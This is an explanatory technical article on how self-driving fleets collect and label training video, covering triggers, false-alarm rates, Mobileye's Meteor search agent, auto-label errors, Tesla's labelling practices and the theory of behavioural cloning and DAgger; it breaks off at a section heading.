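Language models have since made triggers easier to write. Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, had a model turn requests such as "Find me pedestrians when its snowy" into small programs that call an object detector and an image classifier. On 35 hand-labelled street images, programs written in the team's restricted trigger language found 66% of the matching images. Programs the model wrote in ordinary code found 76% but ran more slowly, often because they included irrelevant checks.

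Thirty-five images are far too few to rank the two methods, but the team attributes the errors mainly to the detectors that the programs call. A better-written trigger would still depend on those detectors, and the engineer would still have to know what to request.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Shadow mode can find errors that no one has described in advance. *Sure about that?*, a forum thread, summarises an example Tesla gave investors in 2019, in which a car cuts in from the next lane. A network under development runs in customers' cars and continually predicts whether a neighbouring car is about to move in front. Around three seconds later, a program checks whether it did. If the prediction was wrong, the clip is worth collecting, and no one has to label it because the later frames show what the car did.

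In 2021 Tesla compared the new network's output with the older network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Triggers also fired when two cameras gave inconsistent results for the same object. The radar was a particularly useful check because it doesn't fail in the same conditions as a camera. However, TechTalks reports that Tesla had by then begun to ship cars without radar, and in those cars a trigger for disagreement between camera and radar can't fire.

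For an end-to-end network, the natural check is to compare its planned steering and braking with the driver's. This raises many false alarms because, as with displacement error on nuScenes, a plan can differ from the driver's and still be safe. It also misses errors that the network and the driver share, which is worse for safety. If both overlook a cyclist, the network's plan matches the driver's actions, so the comparison doesn't flag the video.

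### Why most uploads are false alarms

Even a good trigger sends back mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a day and something falls off the vehicle ahead once every 10 million miles. If a trigger catches every falling load but also fires by mistake once every 1,000 miles, roughly once a month for a typical American driver, the fleet uploads 2 real events and 20,000 false alarms a day.

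In general, if e is the number of real events per mile, r the share of them that the trigger catches and f the number of false alarms per mile, then

share of uploads that are real = e × r / (e × r + f)

With the figures above, this comes to about one in 10,000. The trigger would have to make 10,000 times fewer mistakes for half the uploads to be real. A small classifier in a car is unlikely to manage that, so the company adds a second filter on its servers, where a much larger network can run without a time limit. The table assumes this filter keeps 95% of the real events, and all the table's figures are again illustrative.

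| Stage | Real events a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the car | 2 | 20,000 | 0.01% |
| After a filter that rejects 99% of false alarms | 1.9 | 200 | 0.9% |
| After a filter that rejects 99.9% of false alarms | 1.9 | 20 | 8.7% |

With the better filter, one person could quickly review the remaining 22 or so clips and would have 57 real examples after a month. A hundred test cars each driving 200 miles a day would together encounter the event about once every 500 days. This is the practical advantage of a large fleet, even though almost everything the trigger selects is useless.

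The second filter reduces the work on the servers but not the uploading. At 45 seconds a clip, the 20,000 false alarms from a single trigger add up to 250 hours of video a day. The filter also has to reject clips that one network has already misclassified. If both networks misclassify the same kind of shadow as a falling mattress, the filter will perform much worse on these clips than on ordinary video.

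A server cannot recover an event that the car failed to upload. If the trigger caught only two thirds of the real events, about the rate that Reis, Rigoll and colleagues measured for their restricted language, the servers would receive 1.3 events a day instead of 2. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold in the car and let the servers reject the false alarms. Karpathy allows for this in the patent, where some images from a tyre trigger contain no tyre and the company quickly discards them.

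Motional's server-side method can also find mistakes that neither the car nor the safety driver reacted to. Its vehicles log their sensor data and their software's output as they drive. A stronger network then labels the logs offline, and engineers search for objects that it found and the car's software missed. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, for example, its cars began to encounter many pedestrians carrying surfboards, which its earlier data from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore did not include. The method requires these logs, and a consumer fleet uploads far too little of its driving to be searched this way.

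### Requests to the fleet

After the first clips arrive, engineers can request more of the same kind from the fleet. Tesla searched for partly hidden stop signs this way. The first clue was that the boxes its software drew around these signs flickered. Each round of clips improves the detector, which can then serve as a more precise trigger for the next round.

The patent also describes requests tied to particular places. If enough cars send clips of an obstruction on the same slip road, the server can instruct other cars to run that classifier whenever they approach the road. It can also tell every car within a certain distance to upload its images whatever the classifier's score. This collects valuable examples that the classifier alone would have rejected, because a classifier trained on a few hundred pictures may miss the object from an unusual angle or when another vehicle partly hides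 it.

Some of the companies in *My Precious Crash Data* also stage dangerous situations. Elluswamy considers this a poor substitute for fleet video because the speed and position of every vehicle would have to be just right. The examples in the October 2025 talk came from customers who were driving manually when something unusual happened.

Such requests keep bringing in similar clips until someone withdraws them. One practitioner interviewed for *My Precious Crash Data* complained that self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". *From Big Data to Fast Data* traces the problem to triggers with a fixed definition of what is unusual. Such a trigger evaluates each moment separately, so it treats the ten-thousandth snowy junction like the first. It also can't adapt when traffic changes and once-unusual events become common.

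Reis, Henle and colleagues propose that the car should instead carry a compact summary of what the dataset already contains and a target for what it should contain. The value of a new clip is then how much it would narrow the gap between the two. A clip of a snowy junction would have a high value at first and almost none once the dataset had enough of them. The paper sets out the method and leaves most of the road testing to future work.

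### Searching by meaning with Mobileye's Meteor

A trigger works only on driving after engineers have deployed it. To find earlier examples of a scenario, they have to search the recordings they already have. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, had a text search for this by 2022. According to its owner Intel, the search covered 200 petabytes of footage and returned thousands of results within seconds for rare scenes such as "tractor covered in snow".

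Such a search can use a vision-language model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The model is trained to give an image and its description similar embeddings. The software converts a query into an embedding and looks for the stored clips with the closest embeddings, so nobody has to tag the clips in advance.

In May 2026 Mobileye announced Meteor, a system in which an AI agent decides what footage to search for. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains how it works. Meteor indexes millions of hours of driving, with embeddings for whole clips, single frames and individual objects. A vision-language model has also described each clip in about 120 words and scored the clip for qualities such as visibility and rarity.

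The agent starts from cases in the training set that the current network gets wrong, and proposes a cause. In one example, it suggested that the network needed to see a head, torso and legs to recognise a person, and gave too little weight to people whose legs or head were hidden. To test this, it wrote search queries such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood", retrieved and ranked the results, and ran the network on the best ones. If the network does significantly worse on these clips than on average, the agent accepts the explanation and passes the clips on for training. Otherwise it treats the original error as a one-off, perhaps caused by a strange frame or a wrong label.

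When Mobileye has too few real clips, it adds synthetic ones from its simulator, Genario. The simulator produces photorealistic versions of a scene with different objects, positions, lighting and weather, according to *Diagnosing the long tail* (Mobileye, 2026).

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the underlying method scenario boosting, and they contrast it with the usual aim of training, which is to minimise the average loss. The loss ℓ measures how far the network's output f(x) for an input x is from the correct answer y. If θ stands for the network's adjustable values, D for the ordinary mix of driving and E for an average, then normal training seeks

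min over θ of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

Scenario boosting replaces the ordinary mix with the worst scenario that the agent can find:

min over θ of max over s of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here s is a scenario the agent can describe in words, such as a motorcyclist riding toward oncoming traffic, and G(s) is a source of retrieved or generated variations on it. The agent looks for the scenario with the highest average loss, and the network is trained to reduce that loss.

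Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the loss is 0.01 in ordinary driving and 1 when a fallen motorcyclist lies in the road, which happens in one clip out of 100,000. Reducing the ordinary loss by just 1% lowers the average loss by 0.0001. Completely fixing the motorcyclist case lowers it by only 0.00001, a tenth as much. The 1% improvement doesn't change the min-max objective at all, because the worst scenario still has a loss of 1.

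The average inside the formula protects against bad data. Classic boosting, a 1990s method that concentrates training on the examples a model gets wrong, can give too much weight to a single mislabelled picture. A wrong label on one clip seldom recurs across a hundred variations of the same scene, so it has little effect on the scenario's average.

The method also has gaps. The maximum covers only scenarios that the agent can identify and name, and the agent starts from errors that the labels reveal. If the labelling software and the driving network both miss a pedestrian, the agent has no error to investigate. The objective also ignores frequency, so a very rare scenario with a loss of 1 takes priority over a common one with a loss of 0.9, even if the common one injures more people. Most published examples concern recognising people and objects, where there is a right answer. For choices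 such as when to overtake, a high loss may only mean that the recorded driver did something different and equally safe.

Neither of Mobileye's posts gives figures on how much Meteor improved a network. Mobileye also sells a rival approach to Tesla's, in which end-to-end networks are components of a larger engineered system, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that more data alone improves driving too slowly. The contrast with Tesla is smaller than the marketing suggests, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count mining a large fleet for rare events among the methods that already help, and Tesla has been doing that for years. Meteor also tries to automate a step Karpathy thought a person had to do, working out what kind of situation the network handles badly.

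### Events that leave no trace

All these methods need a sign that something happened, such as the driver braking, a high classifier score or a failed prediction. Suppose a child steps off the kerb at dusk and passes just behind the car, and neither the driver nor the network detects the child. The car doesn't brake, the predicted path matches the actual one, and the clip is never uploaded. The near miss is then absent from the next network's training data, and the company may never know it happened.

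The gap can affect testing as well as training. According to Elluswamy, Tesla also uses its data engine to build a balanced evaluation set. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Tesla's collection process as the source of new tests. If the triggers miss a kind of event, it can be absent from both the training and evaluation sets, in which case the network's score will not show the weakness.

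There is some evidence that Tesla has had trouble finding even crashes in its data. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating crashes in which FSD was driving in glare, dust or other conditions that impair the cameras. In several of them, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and either did not recognise that visibility was poor or warned the driver too late. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes Tesla may have under-reported them as a result.

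NHTSA (2025) opened a separate inquiry into crash reports that Tesla submitted months late. Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Both cases are about reporting crashes to a regulator, and they don't show which clips Tesla trains on. But a crash is about the most conspicuous event a car can record, so failures that don't cause a crash are presumably easier to miss.

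Developers can recover some of the events that triggers miss. A clip that a car uploaded because of hard braking may also show a cyclist in the background that the car missed, and a stronger network on the servers can find the cyclist. Developers can also request every image from a known trouble spot. The most direct remedy is to upload some driving at random. In the illustrative fleet above, a random sample of one mile in 10,000 would come to 2,000 miles a day, or about 67 hours of video at 30 miles an hour. That is enough to reveal mistakes the network makes every few hundred miles, but an event that occurs once in 10 million miles would turn up only about once every 14 years.

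### Consent, privacy and borders

Fleet video shows people who never agreed to be filmed, and together with location data it can reveal where a car's owner lives and works. According to the patent, a company may make location data anonymous and may need owners to opt in. If owners can refuse, the fleet's video comes only from those who accept, and their roads and habits may differ from everyone else's.

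Tesla also collects data with its own test cars. In its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*, which covers these cars but not customers' cars, Tesla promises that it does not link their recordings to other data that could identify people, and that the cars cannot perform facial recognition. The companies in *My Precious Crash Data* limit what they collect, combine records, and process data locally. Triggers fit this approach well, since the car examines most of its video without sending it anywhere. But a stronger network cannot check any clip that stays in the car for privacy reasons.

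National laws can also limit which video is sent back. China's 2021 rules on automotive data, for example, require companies to store sensitive road video in the country unless it passes a security assessment for export, so a trigger may work perfectly there and still add nothing to a training set in the United States. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla's first release of its driving software in China had used "literally zero China data". He did not give the reason, and presented this as proof of how well the network generalises.

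## How raw video becomes a training target

Before a network can learn from an uploaded clip, a developer needs a target, which is the output the network should have given. Targets come from software that labels the scene afterwards, from what the driver did, and from people who judge whether the driving was good. All three sources are sometimes wrong, and a network can learn their errors.

### Labelling a scene with hindsight

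A driving network has to process each camera frame before the next one arrives. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Tesla's cameras recorded 36 frames a second in 2023, which leaves about 28 milliseconds per frame. Auto-labelling software has no such deadline and can use later frames in the recording to label earlier ones.

*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, developed by Waymo researchers. It processes lidar recordings of about 20 seconds, at ten scans a second. The software draws a three-dimensional box around every object it detects in each scan. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object, and the software collects all the lidar points that fell on that object during the clip. A simple classifier then uses the whole track to decide whether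 the object moved, and it is right for more than 99% of vehicles.

If the object is a parked van, the software merges its points from all the scans and fits one box to them. The scans show the van from different angles, so together they reveal its length even if the first scan caught only a rear corner. If the van is moving, the software refines the box for each moment using the scans just before and after it.

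The finished box then becomes the label for the first scan too, and an in-car network trained on such pairs learns to estimate the whole van from one corner. If the van was completely hidden in the first scan, the label would teach the network to report vehicles it can't detect, so developers have to remove such labels.

Software can also combine recordings from several cars that passed through the same junction by aligning them on kerbs, lane lines and other fixed features. A clear view from one car can then supply the label for a stretch of road that another car filmed through heavy spray. The traffic is different on each pass, so this helps only with the road and fixed objects.

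Cameras don't measure distance directly, so software that labels video has to estimate it. *MonoSOWA* (2025) describes a labelling method that takes about 1.3 seconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor, with more than half of that time spent estimating depth. The method also relies on a detector to outline each object. When the researchers replaced these outlines with hand-drawn ones, the network trained on the labels became significantly more accurate, so errors in the detector's outlines had evidently carried through to the network.

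Qi and colleagues found that their automatic labels were about as good as human ones on the segments they tested. Two years later, *DetZero* (2023) reported the first system to beat the average human labeller on Waymo's public dataset. The comparison favoured the software, because the people had relabelled single frames, while both the software and the reference labels drew on many. The result therefore reflects the advantage of using many frames at least as much as any skill at recognising objects.

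*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a person needs seven seconds to draw a box around an object. At that rate, the six billion labelled objects in Tesla's 2021 training set would have taken 11.7 million hours, so software must have produced most of the labels. Tesla closed a labelling centre in San Mateo, California, in 2022 as it automated the work. But its labelling staff in Buffalo, New York, grew by 54% in six months, to 675 in February 2023, according to The National (2023). By then, some of them were judging how people drove.

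### How wrong the labels are

Griffin and colleagues had general-purpose vision-language models label images that people had already labelled, and compared the results with an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the software's boxes that match a human's box, and recall is the share of the humans' boxes that the software found. The best model scored 0.785 on ordinary web photographs but only 0.499 on Berkeley DeepDrive, a public set of images from cars. Software that missed half the objects and got half its boxes wrong would score about 0.5. But labelling 70,000 driving images took only 19 minutes and 29 cents' worth of computing, compared with an estimated $46,000 for a commercial annotation service. These models processed one image at a time, so a system that also uses later frames should do better.

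A developer can keep only the boxes that the labelling model is most confident about. Griffin and colleagues warn against setting the confidence threshold too high, because the remaining labels are precise but leave out too many objects. Training treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background, so it penalises the network for detecting that person.

Human labels have gaps too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people search four well-known datasets again, with at least 11 people judging what each object was. They found 5% more objects in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and 60% more in KITTI. The KITTI figure overstates accidental omissions, because its makers had deliberately marked some regions as "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators clearly agreed on, the missing ones equaled 2.4% of KITTI's original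 labels and 3.6% of Cityscapes'.

The new labels also changed the detectors' scores. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels but 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. This suggests that YOLOv8-L had learned which objects KITTI's annotators tended to leave out.

Some labels are in the wrong place because objects move while the lidar is scanning. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at motorway speed travels three metres in that time. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found that annotators had fitted boxes to the lidar points without correcting for when each point was recorded. Boxes were up to 2.5 metres out, and the error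 grew with the object's speed. The team examined only ten sequences from each of three datasets, and the ten from Argoverse 2 were those with the fastest traffic, so errors across a whole dataset are probably smaller.

To estimate how such errors affect a benchmark, researchers added random errors of similar size to Argoverse 2's test labels. A leading detector's score fell 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0, which is more than its 2.3-point lead over an earlier method. Because the experiment changed only the test labels, it did not measure how much better a network would drive or detect after training on corrected ones. The researchers left that more important question for future work.

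Networks can overcome some kinds of label error. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) adapted four detectors from cars to a bicycle, using 941 frames labelled by software. Against human labels on held-out scenes, the auto-labels scored 63.9. After training on the auto-labelled frames, all four detectors scored higher than that, gaining between 13.7 and 23.4 points over their earlier versions. These gains were large, though the test set had only 86 hand-labelled frames.

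A network can be more accurate than its labels when their errors are random. If half the boxes are too far left and half too far right, the network does best by placing its own boxes in the middle. Consistent errors don't cancel out. The boxes that Justo Miro and colleagues examined in Argoverse 2 tended to sit ahead of moving vehicles, and a network trained on many such boxes would learn to place vehicles too far forward. The auto-labels in *DetZero* consistently included fewer pedestrians than the human labels, especially far away. The network trained on them raised fewer false alarms than one trained entirely on human labels, but it may also have learned to ignore distant pedestrians.

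Software that searches for label errors catches only some of them. The best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested on Cityscapes found 44% of the real errors, and 72% of the labels it flagged were false alarms. If a company labels its training and test sets with the same software, an error common to both sets will not lower the test score.

### The driver's action as the target

Boxes tell a network what is in the scene, but an end-to-end network also needs to learn what to do there. The recording already contains one answer, which is the path the driver took. Much like displacement error on nuScenes, a simple training loss compares the planned position (x̂, ŷ) with the recorded one (x, y) at each future moment t:

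loss = Σₜ (|x̂ₜ − xₜ| + |ŷₜ − yₜ|)

Nobody has to draw or check labels for this kind of target, so it costs almost the same for a million hours of driving as for ten. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* tested how far a network could get mainly on such targets. An earlier network, UniAD, had trained with 3D labels for objects, their tracks, their future motion, the space they occupy and the map. The paper's network, UAD, used none of these labels. It used rough image boxes from an existing detector instead, so it still depended indirectly on the human labels used to train that detector.

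UAD's planned paths on nuScenes were on average 0.13 metres closer to the human driver's than UniAD's were. Open-loop errors on nuScenes are weak evidence, but UAD also beat VAD, which like UniAD was trained on labels, by 41 points in closed-loop driving in the CARLA simulator. UAD's designers argue that the cost of three-dimensional labels would otherwise limit how much data such a network can use.

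A recorded path shows what the driver did, but not why. A driver who slows near a bus stop may be responding to a child, a bump in the road or a phone call. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how some newer datasets address this by adding written explanations that connect a driving decision to visible evidence. Writing these explanations is another labelling task, and they can be wrong too.

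The larger problem is that the loss function counts whatever the driver did as correct, so when many drivers share a bad habit, the network gets the lowest loss by copying it.

### Stop signs

Tesla's engineers designed the "rolling stop" behaviour that led to the company's 2022 recall, though people often cite it as a case of a network copying human habits. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla describes a function, released in October 2020, that let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The driver had to enable it in the settings, and the car used it only where visibility was good, no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists were near, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

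The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla removed the function with a software update. The company knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues" because the car continued only when it had a clear view (Claims Journal, 2022).

FSD version 12 provides better evidence that the network copies human drivers. Musk said while demonstrating it in August 2023 that it had no code telling the car to stop at a stop sign. During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign and rolled over the painted line. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had specially trained the network to obey them because regulators insisted, according to Kothari.

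The 0.5% is Tesla's own figure, and it depends heavily on the definition of a stop. If the wheels must be completely still, a car creeping at half a mile an hour counts as not stopping. But if the figure is even roughly right, copying ordinary drivers would teach a network to make rolling stops. Full stops would make up one example in 200, so each would need 199 times the weight of a rolling stop for the two groups to have equal influence.

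Collecting only the full stops also biases the training data. Drivers may stop completely mostly when another car is coming, and a network trained on those clips would then see few full stops at empty junctions, where people are most tempted to roll through.

Traffic violations can also have causes other than copied driving. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta, and the notice again listed incomplete stops, along with driving straight from a turn-only lane (Fortune, 2023). FSD then still relied on more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, so engineers' rules or a misread lane marking could explain these faults. NHTSA has since questioned Tesla about similar lane violations across all versions of FSD, but its questions do not establish whether newer networks learned the behaviour from drivers.

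Labelling instructions can also teach a network to break traffic rules. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla labellers, and some said the company had told them to ignore signs banning U-turns or right turns on red, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* quotes one former worker who called this a "driver-first mentality" and thought the aim was to make the car drive like a person. If the account is accurate, using video only from law-abiding drivers would not have prevented the problem.

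### Choosing which drivers to copy

Developers can reduce the number of faults a network copies from human drivers by training it only on good driving. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), describes how Tesla did this for the planning network that preceded version 12. Labellers watched customers' clips and graded the driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the network trained on the clips that met this standard. Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff said this selection was why the network would not drive like an average person.

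By early 2023 the network had analysed ten million frames of video, according to the passage Greenspun quotes, or ten million clips, according to Teslarati. The difference is large, since ten million frames at 36 a second is only about 77 hours of video from a single camera.

Grading works best for faults that show on video, such as braking late or drifting out of a lane. A labeller can't easily tell a skilled driver from a lucky one who never checked the blind spot, because both clips end well. Grades also depend on the chosen standard. Passengers may give five stars for a smooth, prompt ride even if the driver was ten miles an hour over the limit.

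People can grade only a small part of what a fleet records, and developers have begun to automate the grading. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a network called the Critic to find poor driving in more than 100 million miles that its cars have driven autonomously. The flagged cases are then used to train the driving network in a simulator. A critic network applies the same standard to every mile, so any kind of bad driving that the standard doesn't cover will go unflagged across the whole fleet.

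### Takeovers as labels

When a driver takes over from the system, the recording seems to contain two labels, either of which can be false. One is that the network's driving just before the takeover was wrong, and the other is that the driver's actions just after it were right.

| | The driver takes over | The driver does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| The car was driving dangerously | A real error, though it began before the takeover | The driver was not looking, or luck prevented a crash, so the clip passes for good driving |
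| The car was driving acceptably | The driver was nervous, impatient or had changed plans | The clip shows acceptable driving |

One owner who reviewed version 12 for Torque News pressed the accelerator at every stop sign because the car seemed to wait too long. If Tesla treated those presses as corrections, the network would learn to shorten the stops that Tesla had specially trained it to make.

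Drivers also learn where they dislike the system's behaviour and step in early. One owner, commenting on Greenspun's post, often took over at left turns across traffic and right turns on red, and wrote, "Until it gets better I just know where I'm going to intervene." When a driver takes over early, the recording can't show whether the network would have made a mistake.

Other takeovers clearly prevent harm. In a May 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management, two former Tesla employees described clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians on a crossing and the driver took control at the last second. Even here the driver's action is a poor target, because it comes too late. A driver who needs a second and a half to react at 30 miles an hour travels 20 metres after the error becomes visible, and then has to brake hard. The network should learn to slow gently much earlier,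 but the recording contains no example of that. Software or a person must work out the better response afterwards, using the later frames that show where the pedestrian was.

A clip without a takeover can also be a bad training example. If a developer counts every mile without a takeover as good driving, the training set may include clips of a car drifting towards an empty cycle lane while its driver looks away from the road. Drivers who trust the system more may watch it less, so fewer takeovers can mean either that the system is driving better or that drivers are supervising it less closely.

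### The labellers' account of their work

The same investigation gives the most detailed recent account of how Tesla's labelling works. Reuters interviewed nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. The journalists did not see the videos, so they relied on the employees' descriptions, and Tesla did not respond to their detailed questions. The labellers mostly watched preselected clips, so their accounts show what kinds of failure occurred but not how often.

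Hundreds of labellers in a Utah office mark examples of good and bad driving in video from cars using FSD, and escalate problems to the engineers. Employees could see only the clips managers assigned to them, and might never see FSD's worst failures. Separate teams worked on particular weaknesses, such as recognising school buses.

Three employees described a team in Palo Alto that reviewed near-misses with pedestrians and needed special permission to view the footage. One source said its informal name was the "trauma team". Engineers guarded these clips closely, but clips occasionally reached other teams. Limiting access protects the people in the videos and spares most staff from distressing footage. It also means the labellers who grade routine driving may not know which ordinary-looking mistakes have nearly killed someone.

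Five of the former labellers said priorities kept shifting with instructions from Musk and the engineers. Four former employees said managers often started projects after news reports or social media posts showed FSD making a mistake. In one online video, sunlight reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down, which led to a project on glare. News reports about cars failing to stop at railway crossings led to another. In the months before the Austin robotaxi launch, the Utah staff mainly prepared for it.

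Responding to public complaints is sensible up to a point, because they can reveal faults that the fleet's triggers missed. But people post what is striking or easy to film, so the company could take longer to label examples of a less visible fault that injures more people, unless it also ranks faults by how often they occur and how much harm they do.

The former labellers also described chronic turnover, which they blamed on monotonous work and generally low pay. Turnover probably affects the labels too, because deciding whether a driver left a motorcyclist enough room takes judgement, and new workers need time to learn a common standard. If each group of workers applies a different standard, the network receives conflicting targets for the same situation.

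Five employees said that clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. One said the cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 miles an hour after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Another reported a car going 60 in a 25-mile-an-hour zone. Copied human driving may explain some of this, because human drivers speed too, and if nobody marks the speeding in their clips as a fault, the network is trained to reproduce it. But it can't explain all of it, because Tesla chose to make the Mad Max mode more aggressive.

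## Learning to drive by copying recorded drivers

The simplest way to train on the chosen recordings is behavioural cloning, which adjusts a policy until it reproduces the recorded drivers' actions. It needs no simulator and no written rules about good driving. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* as still the dominant way to train end-to-end networks. Its main weakness is that recordings contain only the situations human drivers got into, and a network that steers the car will get into others.

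### The behavioural cloning objective

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

For each recorded moment i, oᵢ is the camera image and the car's speed, cᵢ is a navigation command such as "take the next left", and aᵢ is what the driver did. Training adjusts the parameters θ of the policy π to minimize the total loss ℓ between the policy's output and the drivers' actions.

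The network needs the command because an image of a junction can't show which way the driver meant to go. Drivers also take different paths under the same command. If half of them pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs one path and trains on squared error gets the lowest loss by outputting a path between the two, which hits the branch. This is one reason newer networks, such as DrivoR, output many candidate paths and select one.

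The same recorded path can also have different causes. *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves into the left lane, whose driver may be about to turn left or may be going straight on and driving aggressively. The paper's network first learns the path a car would take on an empty road, which software computes from the map, the speed and the command. It then learns from the human recordings only how drivers depart from that path. It performed well with just the 20% of recordings that had the largest departures.

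The full version scored 91.2 on NAVSIM, about the same as MemoryDrivoR scored without any view of the traffic, so the overall score is weak evidence of how the network responds to other cars. Wei and colleagues do report clearer gains in scenes with a lot of interaction.

### Covariate shift

Suppose a cloned policy is driving at 30 miles an hour on a straight road, and a steering error leaves the car pointing half a degree to the right. The car drifts about 12 centimetres a second, so after five seconds it is more than half a metre off its line and close to the kerb. Attentive drivers seldom let a car get there, so the recordings contain few images from that position and few examples of steering back. The policy's output is therefore largely guesswork. If it steers the wrong way, the next image will be even less like anything in the training data.

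This gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives is covariate shift. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express it as a difference between two averages of the same loss:

what cloning minimises: E[ℓ(s, π)], with situations s that the recorded driver reached

what good driving requires: E[ℓ(s, π)], with situations s that the policy π itself reaches

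A developer can compute the first average from stored video. The second changes whenever the policy changes, and the developer can sample it only by letting the policy drive, on a road or in a simulator.

### How fast the errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage the shift can do. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the driver's choice in a situation taken from the recordings. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the human driver's, then

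J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The first mistake can come at any of the T decisions, with probability ε each time. It may put the car in an unfamiliar situation where the policy gets every remaining decision wrong, up to T of them. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × ε × T, or εT².

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A developer first trains a policy on the expert's driving, then lets the policy drive and records every situation it reaches. The expert states the right action for each of them. The developer adds these pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. Apart from constants, the bound becomes

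J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. It is small if the expert can recover within a few decisions, but if the mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute, so T is 600. If the error rate ε is one in a million, T²ε is 0.36. With u set to 1, uTε is 0.0006, which is 600 times smaller. For a ten-minute drive, the figures are 36 and 0.006. The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because its ε is the error rate in situations the policy reaches by itself, where a low rate is harder to achieve.

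Both figures are upper bounds. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the cost grows with T², but a particular car on a particular road may do far better than the bound.

Ross and colleagues also tested the idea in a racing game where a badly steered kart falls off a track floating in space. They trained a simple controller to steer from small images of the screen, using about 1,000 training examples per lap. When it learned only from a human player's laps, extra laps didn't improve its steering, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed the player recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never fell off after 15.

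### When cloning does better than the old bound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the T² growth depends partly on how the developer measures mistakes during training. They analysed a loss that many developers already use, the logarithmic loss:

loss = Σᵢ log(1 / π(aᵢ | oᵢ))

Here π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy assigned to the action the driver took. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss rises steeply as the probability approaches zero.

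With this loss, the extra penalty from cloning grows only in proportion to T if the driver always does the same thing in the same situation, the network can represent the driver's behaviour exactly, and the same network makes every decision in the drive. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, collecting corrections brings no general improvement without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

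Self-driving networks meet the third condition but probably not the other two. Human driving varies, and drivers act on things the cameras may not record, such as a siren. When the expert's behaviour varies, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T² in the worst case, so a drive twice as long would need four times as many. Asking the expert for corrections doesn't remove that worst case, although the growth is slower when poor choices are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues think that cloning's instability and the benefits of corrections are probably real in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain them. Quadratic growth is therefore not inevitable in cloned driving, but no theorem yet guarantees that a network trained on human video avoids it.

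### Takeovers as a partial form of DAgger

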